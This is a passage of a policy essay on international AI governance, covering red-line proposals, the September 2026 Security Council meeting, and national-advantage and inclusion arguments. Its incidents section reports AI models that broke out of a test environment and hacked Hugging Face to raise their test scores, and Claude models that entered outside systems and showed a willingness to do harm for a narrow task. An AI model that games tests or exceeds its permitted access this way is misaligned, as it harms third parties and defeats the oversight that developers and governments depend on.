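The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Bengio, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, whatever the benefit. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its dangerous abilities.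 Scientists don't speak for their governments, but the statement shows that people on both sides of the US-China rivalry can agree on a list of limits for AI.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on such limits. A year later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), civil society groups were still urging governments to open negotiations. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The groups wanted governments to limit it until developers could do it safely. They reasoned that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap.

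This is a better reason for taking the issues in a strict order than the size of the possible harm. If the groups are right, limiting self-improvement first leaves time to deal with every other problem, including those unrelated to extinction. The argument should therefore appeal even to a minister who cares mainly about jobs or children's safety. But it depends on self-improvement being both near and fast, and on limits that someone can check.

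Aguirre (2026) wrote *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems before developers build them and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. Aguirre also wanted countries to bar companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements, and to halt the most dangerous kinds of development, especially recursive self-improvement.

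The Nordic leaders behind the September Call for Control asked for much less. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, started the appeal to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They proposed testing and an international institution, but didn't call for a halt or say that access to AI's benefits should wait. More than 27 heads of state and government had signed within a few days, by AI Safety Connect's count.

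Some company heads accept much of the argument too. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both called for slower AI development. AI companies have argued that competition prevents any of them from stopping while the others continue. Bengio disagreed, telling the Council that the companies can slow down if they wish to and that the race was "the product of choices" they had made themselves.

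### What the systems did in 2026

The Call for Control refers to recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and entering real computer systems, but doesn't name any. It most likely means the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that became public that summer.

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". To cheat on the test, the models got out of this environment, reached the open internet and worked out that Hugging Face might hold related material. They then broke into the company's systems and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as reported in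 *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal its models' role. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

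Anthropic's cases had a different cause. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill, and it later found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. The models hadn't escaped from anything, so the leaders' phrase about evading test safeguards fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's.

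Anthropic's staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. That search missed a batch of transcripts, which contained the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare at Anthropic, but the company took until August to find one that dated from January 2026. It has notified everyone affected.

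The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. During the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review with the evaluator METR.

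Two more cases involved OpenAI. The company confirmed that its agents had taken part in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports the second case, in which, according to Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent got into a government website in June and reached non-public information. This gave Australia, at least, an actual example of harm crossing borders. Albanese described the incident to reporters in New York two days after signing the Call for Control.

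### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's high-level week. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, Puel (2026) reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons. Barrot stressed that they had happened even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

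The Council had discussed AI before. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is a transcript of a three-hour debate held a year earlier under South Korea's presidency. But according to Stanciuc, who cites the monitoring group Security Council Report, the 2026 meeting was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Four people briefed the Council on those risks. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

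| Briefer | Threats named | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Losing "control of the future to AI" | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
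| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, including biological weapons; loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | An "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

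All four wanted better reporting of incidents, which is a modest request compared with the argument behind it, since incidents are reported only after something has gone wrong. Altman came closest to accepting a limit, saying that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. But a company might be left to judge its own evidence, a weakness that Bengio's licensing proposal would address by giving the decision to someone else.

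Delangue isn't really a supporter of putting catastrophe first, even though the best-known incident happened to Hugging Face. Delangue warned the Council against fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery and, in Reuters' account, described the July attack from the defender's side, saying "we defended ourselves with AI." Hugging Face had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. If safeguards on American models also stop victims from defending themselves, tighter limits could make some attacks worse.

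Several governments accepted the warning. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Two days earlier, Britain had not joined the Call for Control. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, argued that the Council should build collective defences before a collapse, but warned against both too much regulation and too little. The United States rejected new global controls, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mainly against "digital hegemony".

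### Whether the danger is speculative

Critics have long objected that diplomats shouldn't organise their agenda around something that may never happen. The hosts of the 2025 Paris summit seem to have agreed. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They complain that the French played down "exaggerated anxieties" and that the organisers sidelined the scientists who had written the first International AI Safety Report.

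The 2026 edition of that report, which Bengio chaired, contains support for both sides. It says that loss of control would require AI systems to have certain abilities, such as planning ahead and evading oversight, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The report concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities but were improving at relevant ones, such as working on their own for longer. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release.

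The experts differed widely on how likely a catastrophe was, and those who thought it deserved attention pointed to how severe it could be. More data won't easily settle the disagreement, which is partly about what future systems will be able to do and partly about how much preparation an unlikely disaster deserves.

Most of the incidents became public after the report came out in February 2026, and they strengthen the case for concern. OpenAI's models were skilled enough to get out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic found that its own models would do harm to finish a task. Both companies' mistakes gave the models the opportunity. In Booth's article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one.

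A sceptic can accept all of that and still describe the incidents as ordinary security failures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that software test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. On this view, the remedy is better engineering by the companies, perhaps required by domestic law, rather than a new world body. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do.

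None of the incidents amounts to loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, where people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The attack on Hugging Face ended within days, and its purpose was to get a better test score. The incidents establish that an AI system will attack a third party's computers to complete a task, but whether one could then remain outside human control is still a matter of forecasting.

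Supporters argue that governments should act before an irreversible harm is proven, because by then it will already have happened. But the same reasoning would justify precautions against almost any imaginable danger, so it needs some evidence that the danger is real. There is much more of that evidence after the events of 2026 than there was at the time of the Bletchley summit. It supports testing, containment and incident reporting quite strongly, but it supports halting whole lines of research less strongly, because the case for a halt depends on what much more capable systems would do.

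### Whether the warning serves the companies

Another objection is that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it benefits them commercially. A firm that calls its product a danger to humanity is also advertising how powerful it is. Requiring licences and expensive tests may help large companies, which can afford them, by keeping out smaller rivals. And if governments take responsibility for safety, the public may blame the companies less when something goes wrong.

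Bengio raised the suspicion of a "marketing stunt" before the Council and answered that independent experts had confirmed the models' behaviour. Their confirmation refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account before anyone at OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility. But companies can still benefit from giving a true warning, so their motives matter when they propose remedies.

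OpenAI's record on incident reporting is mixed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, said the legislature's original version would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July incident. He said OpenAI and others lobbied against that version, and the governor signed a weaker one. Two months after the incident, Altman asked the Security Council for accurate and rapid incident reporting. Perhaps the company learned from July, or perhaps it prefers an international standard that may never be adopted to a state law that would bind it now. OpenAI's response to the next strict reporting bill would be better evidence of which explanation is right than another speech.

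Many of the people who warn of catastrophe want measures that AI companies would strongly oppose, so it would be odd to describe their demands as corporate public relations. Aguirre wants criminal liability for executives. AI Safety Connect's signatories object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want auditors who choose what to test and publish what they find.

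Licensing is harder to judge, because Bengio supports it for safety reasons and an established company might support it for commercial ones. Licensing only the most capable models would exempt most small firms, but not one that released a very capable open model. Delangue's warning about power held by "a few companies" applies here, even if Hugging Face has its own commercial interest in openness. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask who gains from each proposed remedy, but it has little bearing on whether the danger exists.

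### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination against job applicants and the spread of false information. Kamala Harris made a version of this point in London during the Bletchley summit. If they are right, putting catastrophe first has a drawback even if the danger is real.

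Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

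Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. If talk of catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, as the critics suppose, a sample this large should probably have shown it.

The experiments can't settle the question for diplomacy, though. A person can worry about two things at once, but a summit has only two days and a foreign ministry has a limited number of AI specialists. The British hosts of Bletchley restricted their agenda to frontier models, which took up time that could have gone to faulty welfare algorithms. The people in the experiments also reported their feelings after reading a few headlines, which is very different from years of official attention to one danger.

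The summit texts suggest that when governments stop talking about catastrophe, they don't necessarily talk about present harms instead. In Paris in 2025 they did turn to jobs, market concentration and energy use, as the distraction theory predicts, but in New Delhi a year later they named no harms at all. Dropping catastrophe from the agenda made room for present harms, but also for investment and growth, which displaced them in New Delhi.

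Some people who work on present harms have also sided with those who put catastrophe first. According to AI Safety Connect, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. The groups behind the same statement listed manipulation of children and systematic violations of human rights among the crises they wanted governments to prevent. At the Security Council, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a UN advocate, spoke about AI's effects on children's attention and relationships.

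How much work on catastrophic risk competes with work on present harms depends on the remedy. An auditor with real access to a company can check for both racial bias and hacking ability, and a duty to report incidents can cover both a wrongful arrest and an AI agent that escapes human control. But a test for bioweapons knowledge does not help someone who was refused a loan by an algorithm. If a government spends its whole AI budget on such tests, critics are right that its focus on catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms, whatever surveys show about public concern.

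## The case for putting national advantage first

Some governments object to strict limits on frontier AI because they expect any country that accepts them to grow more slowly and have weaker defences while its rivals carry on.

People who put national advantage first begin with a forecast, as those who warn of catastrophe do. If AI comes to do much of the work in offices, laboratories and armies, the countries that build the best systems and use them most widely will be richer and better armed than the rest. Suppose two rivals are level and one stops for a year to make its models safer. If the other stops too, both gain some safety. If it cheats, the country that stopped falls a year behind, and the world's most powerful models belong to a government that cared less about safety. People in democracies who make this argument often add that the likely winner would use AI to watch and censor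 its population.

Supporters of this view also argue against regulating too early and against leaving the rules to an international body. Large companies can absorb the cost of early regulation more easily than start-ups can, and patients get useful tools later if officials must approve them first. Voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but not an international secretariat. Safety also takes money and technical skill, and a country with leading AI companies has more of both. A minister could therefore accept every danger on Bengio's list and still think that the best protection is to stay ahead in AI.

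### The American version

Vance set out the American version of this case in February 2025 at the Paris summit, whose statement the United States did not sign. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", resist excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and protect American workers. He warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that buying their technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

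Supporters heard a clean break with Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation, in which officials act before anyone has proved harm. But Vance still supported some international rules, asking for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. In another admiring commentary, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) quotes him as adding that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

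The administration turned these themes into a programme in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In its opening quotation, Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Katten, counts over 90 federal actions, including a joint effort by the Commerce and State departments to export American AI. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, notes that the goals are non-binding, though agencies have instructions to remove rules that might slow AI down.

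The White House plan also addresses safety, calling for research into how to understand and control AI systems and for government tests of frontier models' national security risks. These tests could find the same faults as tests by an international network, but the American government alone would decide what to do about the results.

A year after Vance's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the argument again in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the disappearance of "safety" from the summits' names but suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that focusing on risk gives officials an excuse to centralise control, which makes tyranny more likely. Bengio also fears concentrated power,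 but wants governments to license frontier AI. By Kratsios's reasoning, an authority strong enough to license AI worldwide would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world abandoned for decades. The comparison is a fair warning against too much caution, but it can also support being cautious. Public opposition to nuclear power hardened after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so the AI industry has good reason to prevent a first disaster if it wants lasting public support.

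### What a lead is worth

A country can win the race and still be harmed by it if its developers hurry and lose control of a model. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies. Racing without good security can also end up helping the rival, because spies who steal a leading company's model take much of its lead.

The case for putting national advantage first depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. The article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If leads are that short, a country that drops its safeguards to gain one may soon lose the lead and have no safeguards either.

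The best reply is that a lead can give a company time for safety work. A company a year ahead can test for six months and still be first, whereas one a week ahead can hardly stop. On this view, export controls and protection against theft are safety measures because they keep the gap wide. I find no flaw in the arithmetic, but the lead only helps safety if the leader does stop to test. Vance told his audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", which sounds more like a plan to extend the lead than to use it for testing.

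There is better evidence that wealth and skill can make AI safer. Anthropic could search its huge store of transcripts for dangerous behaviour because it had the computing power and a model that could read them. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A poor country with strict rules but no engineers could have done neither. Resources make precautions possible, but someone has to insist on them. OpenAI had plenty of money and skilled staff, yet its test environment leaked.

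### Rules and adoption

Vance told the Paris summit to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, because the rules may protect the companies from competitors. He gave the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as an example of a burdensome law. He said it left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users.

This is a good argument against rules that treat every developer alike, but a much weaker one against a duty that covers only the most capable models. Leaving large companies alone also doesn't obviously help their challengers. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that America's biggest AI and chip companies were each worth more than all the companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index combined. These companies are the incumbents, and the administration wants to export their products.

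Deregulation also doesn't guarantee adoption. A hospital may be free to buy a diagnostic tool and still refuse because nobody has settled who pays when it makes a mistake. Kratsios largely conceded this. He called adoption the "critical bottleneck" and named a lack of public trust and a lack of regulatory clarity as the main obstacles in the United States. He also said that policies protecting the public interest were necessary to earn trust. For developing countries, he added shortages of finance and technical skill, which repealing rules does not fix.

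He proposed regulating AI by its use, updating each sector's existing rules. That would suit the hospital well, since medical regulators understand the harm a misdiagnosis can do, but it does less about frontier risks. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, which a regulator of hospitals or banks would have had no reason to monitor.

### National rules and harms that cross borders

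"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi. He argued that governance must be local because it must serve "particular people," and that international efforts were often either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. Some people who want stronger international rules also appeal to democracy. Sam Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to the public should help make them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

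The administration has not applied the principle evenly. Vance said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. But European governments answer to voters too, and those voters may want stricter rules than Americans do. The administration can reply that a European rule might be disguised protectionism, or might change the product that Americans get. Both complaints may be justified in particular cases. But in making them, the administration accepts that one country's rules affect people in another, which is a reason for governments to negotiate over those rules.

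Kratsios repeated the refusal at the Security Council in September 2026. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with new global structures, ABC News reported. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, quotes his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices.

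According to the Center on International Cooperation, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database that held health statistics. Sharing best practices might have helped Australia secure the database, but it would not have obliged anyone to tell Australia about the intrusion. Australian voters also cannot remove the American officials who oversee OpenAI.

Defenders of the American position can answer that a world regulator would be slow and would give a say to governments that might abuse it. Narrow deals could handle particular dangers instead, like the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on that week. This is a strong argument against a single global authority, but much of what the briefers asked of the Council was narrower, such as common tests and prompt notice of incidents. The channel between the United States and China also does not cover countries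 like Australia or Kenya, which would each need their own agreement.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump continued to oppose international control during the autumn, even as his account of the danger changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that "There is no global government", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). In the Semafor commentary *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping.

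By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). That condition makes American safety policy depend on what Chinese developers do. A guardrail that seems acceptable one month could seem too restrictive the next, after a strong Chinese release.

On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed very careful management. News organisations differ on which regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) refers to "robust regulations". The difference matters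 because a president who rejects only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) summarised the speech as a promise to manage the risks while resisting measures that stifled development.

By early December the president had accepted that AI needed some guardrails, a real change from "hoax", but he had not made clear how strong a domestic law he would tolerate. Whether the change affects any company will depend on what he signs.

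### Sovereignty and investment in Europe

European leaders also want wealth and power from AI, but many see dependence on American suppliers as one obstacle. Their aim is usually called AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run important services on AI that no foreign government or company can cut off. This takes money, and French organisers hoped the 2025 Paris summit would attract investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by the United States and China, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron used the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to the American "drill, baby, drill", to promote France's nuclear electricity as a way to power AI.

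The EU kept the AI Act but postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulation can also serve sovereignty, because a government that buys most of its AI from abroad has few other ways to influence the sellers.

American officials think Europe is pursuing the wrong kind of sovereignty. At a Washington summit in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, criticised governments that wanted to control every layer of the supply chain at home. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Kratsios had also called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country.

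Helberg and Kratsios are probably right about self-sufficiency, since even the United States relies heavily on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips. But they represent the main seller, and a European government can accept their point and still want enough computing power of its own to get through a dispute with Washington. The effect on safety is hard to predict, because more European developers at the frontier would mean more competitors under pressure to hurry, but also more engineers who could check an American company's claims for a European regulator.

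### Middle powers that want a share

India and other middle powers are unlikely to overtake the United States or China soon, so for them national advantage means winning a share of the industry, with data centres, jobs and companies of their own. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, the New Delhi summit showcased India's ambition to be a counterweight to both larger powers. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, but one participant reported almost no Chinese presence, which left the Americans with a large audience and little direct competition.

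Kratsios said the United States would help partner countries' leading companies fit their products into the American "stack", the chips, data centres, models and software on which AI runs. US development and export finance agencies would help poorer buyers pay, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. He said of the infrastructure that American companies would sell, "They build it; it's yours." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) likewise describes the American message as one of exporting technology to give partners "sovereign" capabilities.

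However, a country might own a data centre and still not be free to choose its customers. Business Standard noted that, days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, Washington had moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. American officials would reply that every seller of strategic goods sets conditions, and that the owner can still use the machines for its own schools and hospitals. For many buyers that will be a good enough deal, though it gives them less sovereignty than the slogan suggests.

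Countries competing for investment also have a reason to promise light regulation, since a developer can build its next data centre elsewhere. The voluntary text India produced fits this incentive, and it suited Washington. Brookings inferred from the American endorsement that the administration may support non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global bodies. A middle power that wants American investment and an American signature therefore has little to gain from proposing an enforceable duty.

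### Where China fits

China's domestic policy follows the same framing, but under state direction. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) contrasted America's hands-off approach and Europe's regulation with China's expansion through state-backed technology companies. In August 2025 the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 percent uptake for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Since 2023 the government has also required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence opinion.

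The Chinese government both promotes and regulates AI, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American ones. This is evidence against the idea that any regulation would make a country lose the AI race. It doesn't show how much a safety rule would slow a developer, because China's controls on what chatbots can say to the public may cause far less delay than months of testing for dangerous abilities would.

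Chinese diplomats ask for more international cooperation than American ones do. At the Security Council, Fu Cong called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and urged countries to promote open-source models. These requests also serve China's interests, because open models spread Chinese technology to countries that might otherwise buy American, and international limits on the most capable systems would restrain the leading American developers first.

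A self-interested proposal can still be good, and the way to find out is to negotiate its terms. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation. As long as Washington refuses, Beijing can keep asking for global rules without revealing which limits it would accept on its own developers.

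## The case for putting inclusion first

Most governments can neither compete with the United States and China in AI nor restrain them. They buy AI from abroad, or their citizens start using it, and it affects the country whether or not anyone there understands it. People who put inclusion first want these countries to have the means to use and check AI, and a say in its rules. They want diplomats to deal with this before arguing over limits or market share.

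The case for putting inclusion first is partly about legitimacy. Governments rarely feel bound by rules they had no part in writing, so a code drafted by a dozen rich countries may go unenforced elsewhere. The case is also about what poor countries stand to lose. In a district with no radiologist, even a mediocre AI system for reading chest X-rays could save lives this year. The country's health minister may reasonably worry more about never getting such a system than about a model escaping from a laboratory in California.

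Inclusion ought to interest people who fear catastrophe, because a state that can't test AI systems can't protect its people from them. Giving countries the engineers and computers to test them is therefore a safety measure.

### Who can build and test AI

Computing power is very unevenly spread. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. The catalogue covered only part of the world's machines, and companies have built much more since, so the shares may have changed.

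Low-income countries also have few people who can respond to an emergency. Before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cited a World Bank report on incident response teams, which deal with events such as security breaches. High-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six, Global Issues reported. There are over three times as many high-income countries, but they still have more than twenty times as many teams per country.

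Testers in London or San Francisco will also miss some faults because they work mainly in English. In a brief released on 22 November, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. allAfrica reports that the panel saw value in countries testing systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail.

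This is a good argument for testing some dangers locally, but not all of them. A model's ability to break into a hospital's computers doesn't depend much on the local language. For hacking or weapons knowledge, a small country would probably gain more from prompt access to the British institute's results than from its own laboratory, provided it trusted the British to pass on bad news.

### Who makes the rules

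In 2024 an advisory body of experts appointed by Guterres checked which countries belonged to seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the experts found that 118 countries were party to none of them and that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them.

The number of countries left out is striking, but it partly reflects the restricted membership of some of the seven initiatives. One was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined, and another came from the G20. The count is also out of date, since 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, and including it would presumably lower the number. But the declaration imposes no obligations, so endorsing it gives a country little say in how AI is governed.

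Supporters of inclusion also predict that countries left out will ignore the rules, but their evidence for this is weaker. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, notes that most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. That fits the prediction, but the same analysis reports that only a quarter of the countries backing the UN cultural agency UNESCO's much more widely adopted AI recommendation have put its policy tools into practice. Including governments evidently doesn't guarantee that they will implement what they agree to.

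How much noncompliance matters depends on the rule. A duty to test frontier models before release falls on a few companies in a few countries, so it would work about as well if countries without such companies, such as Togo, ignored it. But a single country can undermine a ban on hosting a dangerous model by declining to enforce it, because servers there can reach users everywhere.

### What African governments say they worry about

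If missing the benefits of AI is the larger risk for many countries, their governments' statements should reflect that. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan tested something close to this. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They read each document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the plans were about institutions.

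Every strategy scored "high" on development. Only Nigeria and Morocco scored "high" on safety, while six of the thirteen countries, including Egypt, Senegal and Zambia, scored "low". When governments discussed safety, they focused on harms that are already visible, such as disinformation, bias, privacy breaches, cybercrime and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural risks, such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue their own goals.

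These near-term fears are based on real events. During Kenya's 2022 election, doctored audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tension, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use its tools to influence Ghana's presidential election. A minister who has seen this happen has reason to want safeguards, with or without a theory of runaway AI.

The ratings also show a difference between what governments write and what they say. Of the nine countries in both parts of the study, four (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) had strategies that scored higher on safety than their speeches, and only South Africa had speeches that scored higher than its strategy. Ethiopia's strategy scored "medium-high" and its speeches "low". Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Perhaps officials write strategies partly for donors and foreign experts,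 while leaders talk to voters about growth. Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can soon carry out.

The study covers a small sample of the most engaged governments, leaves out some material because it lacked translations, and reports no check of whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. The line between near-term and structural risk is also blurry. For example, Kenya's government lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms among its concerns, which sound a lot like the concentrated power and dependence that the study finds largely missing.

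Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety can wait, because some of the harms are already happening and early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. They also suspect that technology companies influence which issues governments regard as urgent, and they don't conclude that African governments have their priorities right.

### India's version

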